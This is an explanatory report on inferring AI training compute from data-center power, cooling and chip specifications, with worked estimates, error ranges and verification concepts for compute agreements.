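# Estimating AI training compute from electrical power, cooling and cluster networking

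## What is being inferred, and from which physical evidence?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Developers often don't disclose the total, so researchers and governments have to estimate it indirectly. They can start with the physical plant, because a large training run uses a building full of specialized chips. The biggest such sites draw as much electricity as a city, and almost all of it leaves as heat.

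### Why training takes a building

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, to improve its outputs. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the training of a recent frontier model at around 10²⁶ FLOP. Some models take more, such as xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. It took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a cluster equivalent to about 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. At theoretical peak speed, that much arithmetic would take one H100 about 8,000 years and 100,000 of them 29 days. It takes longer in practice because no chip sustains its peak speed.

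The chips also have to stay synchronized. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes conventional training as a loop in which the machines process a batch of data, calculate how the weights should change, and all apply the update before the next batch begins. Because the machines exchange updates so often, developers prefer to put them in one building, where the exchange is fastest. The loop is also visible in the electricity supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a high-power phase of calculation and a low-power phase of communication that alternate about once a second.

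Resistance in a processor's transistors and wires turns the electrical energy it uses into heat. A hall that draws 100 megawatts (MW) must therefore remove 100 MW of heat, minus the little energy that leaves as light through optical fibers. Electrical and cooling equipment provide two measures of nearly the same quantity, so an estimate from one can check an estimate from the other.

### From the power line to the chip

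Electricity for a large site arrives on a transmission line, which in the United States runs at 115,000 to 765,000 volts. Substations lower this in steps to medium voltage, which is still above 1,000 volts. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional route from there. A transformer at the site lowers the voltage to 480 volts in the United States, or 400 in Europe and Asia. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries carry the load between a grid failure and the start of the backup generators, which are usually diesel. Distribution units split the current among the racks, the fridge-sized cabinets that hold the servers.

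Power reaches the racks as alternating current, but chips need direct current. Power supplies in each rack convert it to direct current at between 48 and 54 volts in the designs that *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026) covers. Converters on the server boards then lower the voltage to under one volt. These converters sit right beside the chips, which draw hundreds or thousands of amperes at that voltage.

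Each power conversion wastes some energy before it reaches the chips. A 100-kilowatt (kW) rack needs more than 2,000 amperes at 48 volts, and a 1 MW rack would need about 20,000. Lee and colleagues report that large operators are therefore moving to 800-volt direct current, first inside the racks and later throughout the building. This reduces the number of conversions, so more of each megawatt reaches the chips, and a ratio that holds for a hall built in 2024 may be somewhat off for one built in 2027.

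What a meter measures depends on where it sits along this route. A meter at the substation records all the power the site takes from the grid, including power for cooling, while a meter on the cable into a rack records only the computers in that rack. A grid meter also misses any power the site generates itself. On July 22, 2026, after a fault on a 230,000-volt line, numerous data centers in Northern Virginia switched to their backup supplies, and the grid lost roughly 3,000 MW of load almost at once, according to *Large Load Risk* by Texas RE, a regional body that oversees grid reliability. From the utility's side, this looks like a mass shutdown, even though the load had moved to another source.

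### From the chip to the outside air

Ordinary data centers commonly run at about 10 kW per rack, which fans and air conditioning can handle. A current Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kW, which is too much for air cooling. So a liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate loop of water. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes this exchange as taking place in coolant distribution units, after which chillers and cooling towers release the heat to the surroundings.

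That last step commonly uses either a water-cooled or an air-cooled chiller. A water-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator, moving heat into an outer loop of water that runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. An air-cooled chiller saves water by using fans to draw outside air over its coils, without a tower. Both arrangements need large equipment outdoors, on the roof or beside the building.

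Cooling also uses electricity, as much as 10 to 20% of the total according to Song and colleagues. The chips' power demand can swing within a second, but the water loops take far longer to warm and cool. Cooling equipment is therefore decent evidence of how much heat a site can handle, but poor evidence of what the chips were doing at any given moment.

### The terms

Estimates go wrong surprisingly often because two people use one word for different quantities. The definitions below hold throughout.

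| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | A count of arithmetic operations | Training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ FLOP |
| FLOP/s | The rate at which chips perform them | An H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers |
| Precision | The number of bits used for each number | With 16-bit numbers the same H100 peaks at 0.989 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, half as much |
| Utilization | The share of peak FLOP/s that a training run turns into useful arithmetic | An H100 that completes 0.79 × 10¹⁵ useful 8-bit FLOP each second has a utilization of 40% |
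| H100-equivalent (H100e) | The number of H100s that would match a site's peak rate, at 8 bits unless stated otherwise | A site with a peak of 1.979 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s has 100,000 H100e |
| IT power | Electricity for servers, storage and network equipment | A thousand eight-chip H100 servers at 10.2 kW each, plus 14% for switches and other equipment, need 11.6 MW |
| Facility power | All the electricity the site uses, with cooling and losses | Add 40% for cooling and losses, and those servers need 16.3 MW |
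| Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Facility energy divided by IT energy over a period | A site that uses 109 gigawatt-hours in a year, 100 of them in its IT equipment, has a PUE of 1.09 |

Companies report PUE as a yearly average, but estimating IT power from a site's maximum power requires the ratio of maximum facility power to maximum IT power, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* calls peak PUE. Peak PUE tends to be higher than the average because hot afternoons demand more cooling. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, while Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and 1.4 for most others. For a site with a maximum facility power of 120 MW, Google's yearly average would imply 110 MW of IT power, while a peak PUE of 1.2 would imply 100 MW.

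From the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that for every 100 watts the accelerators draw, the servers as a whole draw 153, all the IT equipment 174 and the facility 244. The accelerators therefore use about 41% of the facility's power. These figures are for reference designs at full load, and real sites will differ, especially in their cooling.

### Four claims that people confuse

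"This is a 140 MW AI data center" can mean several things, and headline writers switch between them. For example, a hypothetical site could have 140 MW of facility power and 100 MW of IT power.

A site's *power capacity* is the power that its transformers, generators and coolers can support. Planned and built capacity can differ because big sites open in stages over months or years. Companies do not always make these stages clear when they announce the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so the gap between announced and currently operating capacity can be very wide.

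*Installed compute* is the peak rate of the chips in the racks. A hundred megawatts of IT power could run about 69,000 H100s. On Parshall's figures, the most efficient recent servers need about half as much power per H100e, so the same hall would hold around twice the compute if it used them. The hall could also be half empty and have the same substation.

The *compute available to one training run* includes only chips that one developer controls, that are connected by a fast enough network, and that aren't needed for other work such as inference (running finished models for customers). Outsiders know least about this quantity. AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers, and Epoch AI concedes that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it or how much of it they use.

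*Applied compute* is the amount a particular run used. It depends on the run's length and on utilization, neither of which can be inferred from the building's structure. Suppose the developer in the example used half of the 69,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilization. The run would use about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the whole hall's theoretical maximum for that month. Only part of a developer's research computing goes into the model it releases. According to estimates that Ostrovsky reports, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, dead ends and unreleased models.

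For a single site, each of these quantities sets an upper limit on the next but gives little indication of how far below that limit the true value is. The limit is even weaker for a model, because a developer can combine several sites for one training run. Power evidence is most useful for showing that a site could *not* have done a certain amount of training.

### Completeness and correctness

To enforce a limit on training, an inspector has to account for every chip that could train a model and check that the known chips do what their owner declared. Parshall calls these tasks completeness and correctness, terms borrowed from nuclear arms control. In 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq. In 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare, according to a timeline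 from the US Department of Energy (2021).

The division between correctness and completeness is not always clean. For states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three objectives, which are to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The second has a close match in AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses from ruling out undeclared ones, and divides the undeclared ones into hidden data centers and unaccounted use of known data centers. A secret training run on registered chips makes a declaration incorrect, while a room of unregistered chips inside a registered building makes it incomplete, even though the inspector already knows about the building.

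### What shows from outside, and what needs access

According to Epoch AI, three features visible from above together distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories: cooling units with rows of fans, backup generators lined up along the building, and a substation. Successive satellite images also show when crews clear the land and close the roofs. In the United States, diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit, and the public application lists their number and capacity. None of this evidence requires the operator's consent, and nearly all of it concerns power capacity. It also helps make a list of large sites more complete, because a building that sheds a hundred megawatts of heat is hard to miss.

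Utilities hold data that is not public, from customers' meters and from monitors on the local lines that supply those customers. A government could use this data to look for undeclared clusters without entering a building, though Parshall notes that collecting it raises legal and privacy problems in some countries.

Checking correctness generally requires access. Detecting the once-a-second rhythm of training takes a meter at the input of the facility or the rack, and someone has to install that meter and keep the operator from tampering with it. Kimpson and colleagues stress that the meter can be fitted to an existing cable and doesn't require trust in the operator's own hardware. The other technical options are more intrusive. They include devices that intercept the data passing between chips and security features that make the chips log their own activity. Baker and colleagues base their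 verification scheme on such instruments, together with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, and rank satellite images among the less robust supplements. Their scheme has to hold up against a state determined to cheat. Observation from outside is much more informative for someone who only wants to know how large a site is.

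## How are megawatts converted into training FLOP?

Converting a site's power into training compute takes two divisions and several multiplications. Facility power divided by peak PUE gives IT power. IT power divided by the all-in power of one chip, which includes its portion of the server, switches and storage, gives the number of chips. That number is then multiplied by each chip's peak FLOP/s, by utilization, by the length of the run and by the share of the chips that the run occupies:

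training FLOP = (facility power ÷ peak PUE ÷ power per chip) × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds × share of chips

Developers also use the later part of this chain. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, calculates training compute under the EU AI Act as number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization. A developer can get these numbers from its own logs, but an outsider has to start from electrical power and assume most of the other values.

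### A hundred megawatts, step by step

Take a site with 100 MW of facility power, a peak PUE of 1.2 and only H100s in its racks.

1. IT power is 100 ÷ 1.2 = 83.3 MW.
2. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. With Epoch AI's 14% for switches and other equipment, that comes to 1.45 kW.
3. 83.3 MW ÷ 1.45 kW is about 57,000 chips.
4. At 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each with 8-bit numbers, their combined peak is 1.13 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.
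5. At 40% utilization they do 4.5 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP each second.
6. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so a run that occupies every chip throughout uses about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is slightly less than the estimate for Grok 4. Because every step is a multiplication or a division, a 20% error in any one input changes the answer by about 20%. People outside the company can know some of the inputs much better than others.

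### Rated and measured power

The 10.2 kW in step 2 is the manufacturer's maximum, and servers in use draw less. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by one eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew 1.86 kW when idle and a median of 7.92 kW while training a language model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). It reached 8.48 kW in a stress test that loaded the processors and memory as heavily as possible.

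One server might not be representative of large runs, which use thousands. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined the Brookhaven data with public benchmark runs on up to 64 servers. No workload averaged more than 76% of the rated power, and a GPT-3-sized model on 64 servers averaged 7.67 kW per server. Estimates that used the rated power were off by 27 to 37%. The benchmarks were short (the GPT-3 one took under an hour). They also all ran on H100s, so the 76% figure may not apply to newer liquid-cooled racks, which need less fan power.

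Which figure to use depends on whether the megawatts are a building's capacity or a metered load. Engineers usually size transformers and cooling for the rated maximum, so the rating suits an estimate that starts from capacity. Dividing a metered load by the rated power, however, would undercount the chips by about a quarter.

An operator who knows the measured figures can also fit more servers into the same building. Each Brookhaven rack held five servers, and Latif and colleagues point out that a sixth would fit within the design margin. Six servers running at their measured maximum use 51 kW, the same as five at their rated power. On that basis the 100 MW site could hold about 69,000 H100s, so 57,000 isn't a strict upper limit.

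### What counts as utilization

Most developers report model FLOP utilization (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as the number of tokens (word fragments) processed per second, multiplied by the operations each token requires in training and divided by the hardware's peak FLOP/s. Monitoring software can show a chip as fully busy while it waits for data from its memory, even though its MFU is low. In Latif and colleagues' language-model run, the chips were busy 93% of the time, but that figure is weak evidence of how much useful arithmetic they did.

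Recently reported MFU is well below the 40% in the example. The AI company Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight model, on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 accelerators. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% when the run was going smoothly and 18% on average, both measured against the 16-bit peak. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% and a best of 31% for a much smaller model trained on up to 512 GPUs. The Information reported in 2026 that xAI was getting about 11% from a fleet of around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A whole fleet has lower MFU than a single well-tuned run, partly because research jobs are less predictable.

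Utilization also falls after the main pretraining stage. Beam's was 13.7% in a later training stage on longer texts and 7.7% when those texts reached 512,000 tokens. EngGPT2's stayed well below 10% throughout post-training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates training costs using a plausible utilization range of 15 to 35% for pretraining and much lower values for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results.

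Some published utilization figures are far higher, but they may not measure MFU. *Thomson* gives 85% for one stage and 56% for another. With measured values like these, its estimate for the larger model was 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given. Its totals of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP and 88,000 GPU-hours imply an average of about 65%, three times Beam's rate on chips of the same generation. Some of that gap could be real, but 85% looks more like a measure of how busy the chips were than MFU.

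Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. By convention, even a careful MFU figure excludes this repeated work. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 GPUs whose reported MFU rose from 26% to 33% when the repeated work was included. The chips' own counters showed 34%.

The choice of peak matters even more. On an H100, 40% of the 8-bit peak equals 80% of the 16-bit peak, which is far above any of the MFU figures above. The 40% in the worked example is therefore optimistic even for an 8-bit run and impossible in practice for a 16-bit run.

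### Downtime and run length

A cluster of thousands of chips fails often. Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days and recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. Training typically took ten minutes to resume its first step and another half hour or more to get back to nearly full speed. Reflection also used the cluster for other work for 1.7 days. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the elapsed time. After a batch of fixes, this rose to 92% for the last fifth of the run.

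Run length is harder to infer from outside, though economics limits it. Suppose better chips, better algorithms and larger budgets together multiply what a developer can train by e^g each year. A run that must finish on a given date can last longer if it starts earlier, but it will use older hardware and methods. The value of a T-year run is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. Parshall uses this rule to find the longest run worth starting. With chip price-performance growing 1.37-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency growing threefold and budgets flat, g is about 1.4 and the limit is about 260 days. Growing budgets shorten it further. Actual runs can be far shorter, such as Beam's 22 days and EngGPT2's 23.

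### How developers divide their compute

Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The OpenAI figure is an estimate, while the other two combine spending from the companies' stock-market filings with estimates of the compute used to train each model. The shares would be somewhat higher if measured in FLOP, because experiments use the hardware less efficiently than final runs do.

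Serving customers uses another portion of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference compute in 2025, so about 60% went to research and development. If Anthropic divided that 60% as the other three companies did, final training runs accounted for only 6 to 14% of its total compute spending.

A company's yearly average is a poor guide to any single building, however, because a developer can give one site entirely to a training run for a month and use it for inference for the rest of the year. The occupant can also change. SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, rented its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month after having trouble linking it with its other sites (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Many AI chips aren't used by the leading developers at all. Epoch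 AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### How the errors combine

The table applies this evidence to the 100 MW site over a 100-day window. The last input, the share of chip time, accounts for runs that are shorter than the window or use only some of the site's chips. For example, a 20-day run on half the chips uses 10% of the chip time in the window.

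| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak PUE | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| All-in power per H100 | 1.72 kW | 1.45 kW | 1.21 kW |
| Resulting number of chips | 41,500 | 57,300 | 75,200 |
| Utilization of the 8-bit peak | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Time spent on lasting progress | 77% | 85% | 92% |
| Share of chip time given to the run | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Training compute | 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

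The central case is a fifth of the worked example. It assumes that one run uses 50% of chip time, which is little better than a guess because there are no public data on how much of a typical site one run occupies.

The low and high cases are 86-fold apart, but they require every factor to err in the same direction. For a fairer range, treat each row's low and high as the ends of a 90% interval and suppose the errors are independent. Factors that multiply have logarithms that add, so the combined error factor K follows from the individual ones, k₁, k₂ and so on:

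ln K = √[(ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + …]

On the low side, the factors are 1.17 for PUE, 1.18 for chip power, 2 for utilization, 1.10 for downtime and 5 for the share of chip time. Together they give K = 5.9, compared with 2.7 on the high side. The estimate then runs from 1.4 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still a 16-fold spread.

Because the formula squares the logarithms, the largest errors determine most of the total. On the low side, the share of chip time contributes 83% of the sum under the root and utilization another 15%, so better data on PUE or server power would hardly narrow the range. If an insider confirmed that one run used the whole site for the full 100 days, the central estimate would double to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the error would shrink to about a factor of two either way.

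The step from power to chips is much less uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 into 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The interval allows for a 10% chance that OpenAI's figure was facility power rather than IT power. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending was 1.64 million. If a site's operator discloses nothing, the megawatt figure may itself be an estimate from cooling equipment, which adds some error.

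Assuming that the inputs are independent is convenient but can be wrong. For example, a company whose cluster crashes often may also run it inefficiently. Denain and Wu estimate their ranges from 50,000 random draws. Within each draw, they give every model the same utilization because they regard it as a condition of the period. If they are right, the error won't average out across sites, and a country's total would be wrong by the same proportion as each site's.

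The result is more reliable as an upper limit than as a lower one, because utilization, productive time and the share of chip time can't exceed 100%, but any of them can be close to zero. With the 75,200 chips of the high case and all three at 100%, the site could do 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. At the high case's more realistic rate, a 10²⁸ FLOP run would take nearly six years. That conclusion doesn't require knowing what the operator was doing, but it does require counting all the power and identifying the chips, since newer ones do more per watt. Power use doesn't set a comparable lower limit, because a building can draw 100 MW for 100 days without training anything.

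### Backwards from a finished model

Reflection published enough about Beam to test the conversion in reverse. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the model. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one token. It trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took about 6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 23.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

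Reflection uses a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. At 18% utilization, with 77% of the 21.9 days productive, the run's total compute would require about 5,700 chips. The actual number was 6,144, so the estimate is within 8%. An analyst who assumed 40% utilization and no downtime would have estimated fewer than 2,000 chips.

An estimate that started from the power and used the same assumptions would have been too high. The 96 racks held 6,912 accelerators, but Reflection used only 64 of the 72 in each rack and kept the rest as spares or for minor jobs. At Epoch AI's figure of 1.94 kW of server power per GB300, plus 14%, all 6,912 need about 15 MW of IT power. Someone who knew the chip type and assumed 40% utilization for the full 22 days would have put the run at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three and a half times the true figure. Using the chips' 8-bit peak would have made the estimate seven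 times too high.

After pretraining, Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks, using more than twice as much chip time as pretraining. Only one in five or six of those chips was updating the model at any moment, while the others ran inference to generate attempts at tasks for training. The 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP figure excludes reinforcement learning, and the report gives no FLOP total for it. Comparing an estimate from power with a published figure therefore requires checking which stages of training the figure covers.

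Grok 4 is the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, but it provides a weaker test because its total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is itself an outside estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists xAI's Colossus with 200,000 chips and a 16-bit peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025. Half of those chips would have about the same peak with 8-bit numbers, which fits Epoch AI's description of a cluster equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At that peak, the run would take 72 days at 40% utilization, 116 days at 25%, or almost nine months at the 11% later reported for xAI's whole fleet. The model came out in July 2025, so 116 days is plausible, but the total and the cluster's peak determine only the product of utilization and time.

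## How much do chip generation and number format change the estimate?

The worked example filled a 100 MW site with H100s, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. With Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, the same site would have about 3.7 times the peak 8-bit performance it has with H100s. With the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to meet US export rules for China, it would have little more than a quarter of the H100 figure. The site would need the same power in all three cases, so estimating compute from megawatts also requires guessing which chips the site has and which number format the developer uses.

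### Arithmetic per watt

The table gives peak rates in trillions of FLOP/s per watt. The first figure in each cell uses the rated power of the chip alone, and the second uses the chip's share of its server's power.

| Accelerator | Server power per chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.81 kW | 0.78 / 0.38 | 1.6 / 0.77 (integers only) | – |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.28 kW | 1.4 / 0.78 | 2.8 / 1.6 | – |
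| Nvidia B200 in a GB200 rack | 1.83 kW | 2.1 / 1.4 | 4.2 / 2.7 | 8.3 / 5.5 |
| Nvidia B300 in a GB300 rack | 1.94 kW | 1.8 / 1.3 | 3.6 / 2.6 | 10.7 / 7.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3.05 kW | server 1.3 | server 5.7 | server 11.5 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1.47 kW | 2.4 / 1.6 | 4.8 / 3.1 | – |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.77 kW | 1.3 / 0.87 | 2.6 / 1.7 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.4 kW | 0.84 / 0.55 | 1.7 / 1.1 (integers only) | – |
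| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 1.6 kW | – | 1.0 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 1.3 |

The peak rates come from the manufacturers. Most of the server power figures are calculated from site data. For example, Globaia (2026), a copy of Epoch AI's dataset, lists 20,096 B200s on 42 MW of IT power at a CoreWeave site in Norway. That is 2.09 kW per chip, or 1.83 kW after removing the 14% that switches and other equipment add to server power.

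The chip-only figures for Google, Amazon and Huawei are rougher because they rely on the 1.74 ratio of IT power to chip power that Epoch AI takes from Nvidia's GB200 systems. The Ascend 950DT row is the least reliable because it is based on the chip counts and megawatts that Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* gives for the planned expansion of Huawei's Horinger site, and assumes that the 910Cs there will keep drawing as much power as they do now.

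An estimate based on a building's megawatts should use server power, because comparing chips without their servers can mislead. The B200 does 1.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as the H100 when only chip power is counted, but almost 1.8 times as much when server power is counted, because a larger share of an H100 server's electricity goes to fans, processors and other parts.

Newer chips aren't always more efficient. The B300 does slightly less 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic per watt than the B200, because Nvidia put the extra power into 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin is more than twice as efficient as the B300 at 8 bits but only equally efficient at 16 bits. In the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin, arithmetic per watt of server power grew 3.7-fold at 8 bits (about 39% a year) and 1.7-fold at 16 bits (about 14% a year).

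### Traps in the data sheets

Nvidia usually lists the rate "with sparsity", which assumes that two of every four weights are zero and that the chip skips them. Training mostly uses dense arithmetic, so the applicable rate is half the listed one. The H100 data sheet lists 3.958 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits, so the dense rate used here is 1.979 × 10¹⁵.

Chip counts are hard to interpret because sources count different units. A GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two B200s, and each B200 contains two large pieces of silicon, or dies. The GB200 NVL72 rack therefore has 36 superchips, 72 B200s and 144 dies. In 2025 Nvidia announced a rack of its next generation, Rubin, as the NVL144, counting dies, but it now sells the same design as the NVL72. According to Epoch AI, people in the industry who say "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 B200s.

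Power evidence can show whether a reported chip count refers to superchips or single GPUs. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 50,000 "GB200s" in its first building. If these were superchips, the building would hold 100,000 B200s, which need 209 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's six estimates of facility power per building range from 139 to 190 MW, so the building can hold only about half that many B200s. Someone who used the sparse throughput figure and also counted each GPU as a superchip would overestimate a site's compute by a factor of four.

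### Why fewer bits take less energy

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a few significant digits. To multiply two numbers, a chip adds the exponents and multiplies the digits, and multiplying the digits takes most of the circuitry. Multiplying two n-digit binary numbers by the schoolbook method takes n² one-digit products. The 16-bit format that most developers use for training, bfloat16, has eight significant binary digits and needs 64 products. A common 8-bit format has four digits and needs 16 products, and the usual 4-bit format has two digits and needs four products.

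In practice, the saving is smaller, because chips add up the products at higher precision to keep rounding errors from accumulating. Shorter numbers also save energy outside the arithmetic units. Halving the length of each number halves the bits that move from memory to the chip and between chips, and moving data can use more energy than calculating with it.

The disadvantage is coarseness, since the usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. To cover a useful range, Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per number.

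Some parts of training need more precision than 8-bit formats provide. Each update changes a weight by a tiny amount, and in the common 8-bit format the next value above 1 is 1.125, so a weight of 1 would still be 1 after an update of 0.001. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the weights in 32 or 16 bits, apply the updates to that copy, and round it to 8 bits only for the large multiplications. They also tend to keep normalization, the output layer and parts of the attention mechanism (which relates the words of a text to each other) at higher precision.

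### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers without sparsity. This is an informed judgment, because leading developers rarely disclose their formats.

The best-known public case of 8-bit training is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the large multiplications in a run of 14.8 trillion tokens. The run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Beam's pretraining, so 8-bit training works at that scale. In comparison runs on smaller models, the training loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

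Evidence for 4-bit training is newer and covers smaller runs. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and closely matched an 8-bit run. They had to keep some layers at 16 bits and round some numbers up or down at random so that the errors would average out. In 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, which it had pretrained in NVFP4 on 25 trillion tokens. It uses about 12 billion parameters per token, so its pretraining took roughly 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about 2% of a recent frontier run. A developer could be training at 4 bits on a much larger scale without saying so, and many of the largest sites already have chips that can do it.

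### From peak rate to training speed

Training speeds up by less than the peak rate does, because only part of each step uses the faster arithmetic. Suppose a run at 16 bits spends 70% of its time on multiplications that could use fewer bits and 30% on everything else, such as exchanging updates, reading memory and the operations that stay at high precision. At 8 bits the multiplications take half as long, so each step takes 35 + 30 = 65% of the original time and the run goes 1.5 times as fast. On a B300, 4-bit arithmetic has six times the 16-bit peak, but the run would go only 2.4 times as fast as at 16 bits. The 70/30 split is illustrative, and the real split varies with the model and the network.

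Utilization falls as a result. If the run in this example used 20% of the 16-bit peak, it would use about 15% of the 8-bit peak after switching to 8 bits. An analyst who applies the 16-bit percentage to the 8-bit peak will overestimate the compute.

New generations run into a similar limit. On Epoch AI's figures, Rubin has 3.5 times the B200's 8-bit peak but only 2.75 times its memory bandwidth (22 terabytes per second, up from 8), so operations limited mainly by memory bandwidth will speed up less than the arithmetic. Software problems can also make a peak rate useless for estimating training compute, as happened when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

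Manufacturers' comparisons need the same care. Nvidia advertises that Rubin can train a model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell, the generation of the B200 and B300. Each Rubin needs about 1.7 times the IT power of a B200, so even if the claim holds, the gain per megawatt is 2.4-fold, close to the 2.1-fold gain in peak 8-bit rate. Nvidia also claims 5.4 times the performance per megawatt. Peak 8-bit rates can't explain that figure, so it must depend on a different workload or format.

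### The 100 MW site with other chips

The next table uses the central values from the earlier 100-day estimate and changes only the chips and the number format. Utilization stays at 20%, measured against the peak for the format in use.

| Chips | Number | Training compute at 16 bits | Training compute at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 57,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| B300 | 38,000 | 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
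| Rubin | 24,000 | 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The highest estimate is 7.4 times the lowest. Chip generation changes the estimate by a factor of up to 1.7 if the run uses 16-bit numbers and up to 3.7 if it uses 8-bit numbers. Switching from 16 to 8 bits doubles the estimate on an H100 or a B300 and more than quadruples it on the newer Rubin.

Someone who knew neither the chips nor the number format would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 either way. Adding that to the earlier errors would raise the combined factor from 5.9 to 7.6 on the low side and from 2.7 to 4.1 on the high side. This slightly overstates the increase, because the earlier range for utilization already allowed for 16-bit runs.

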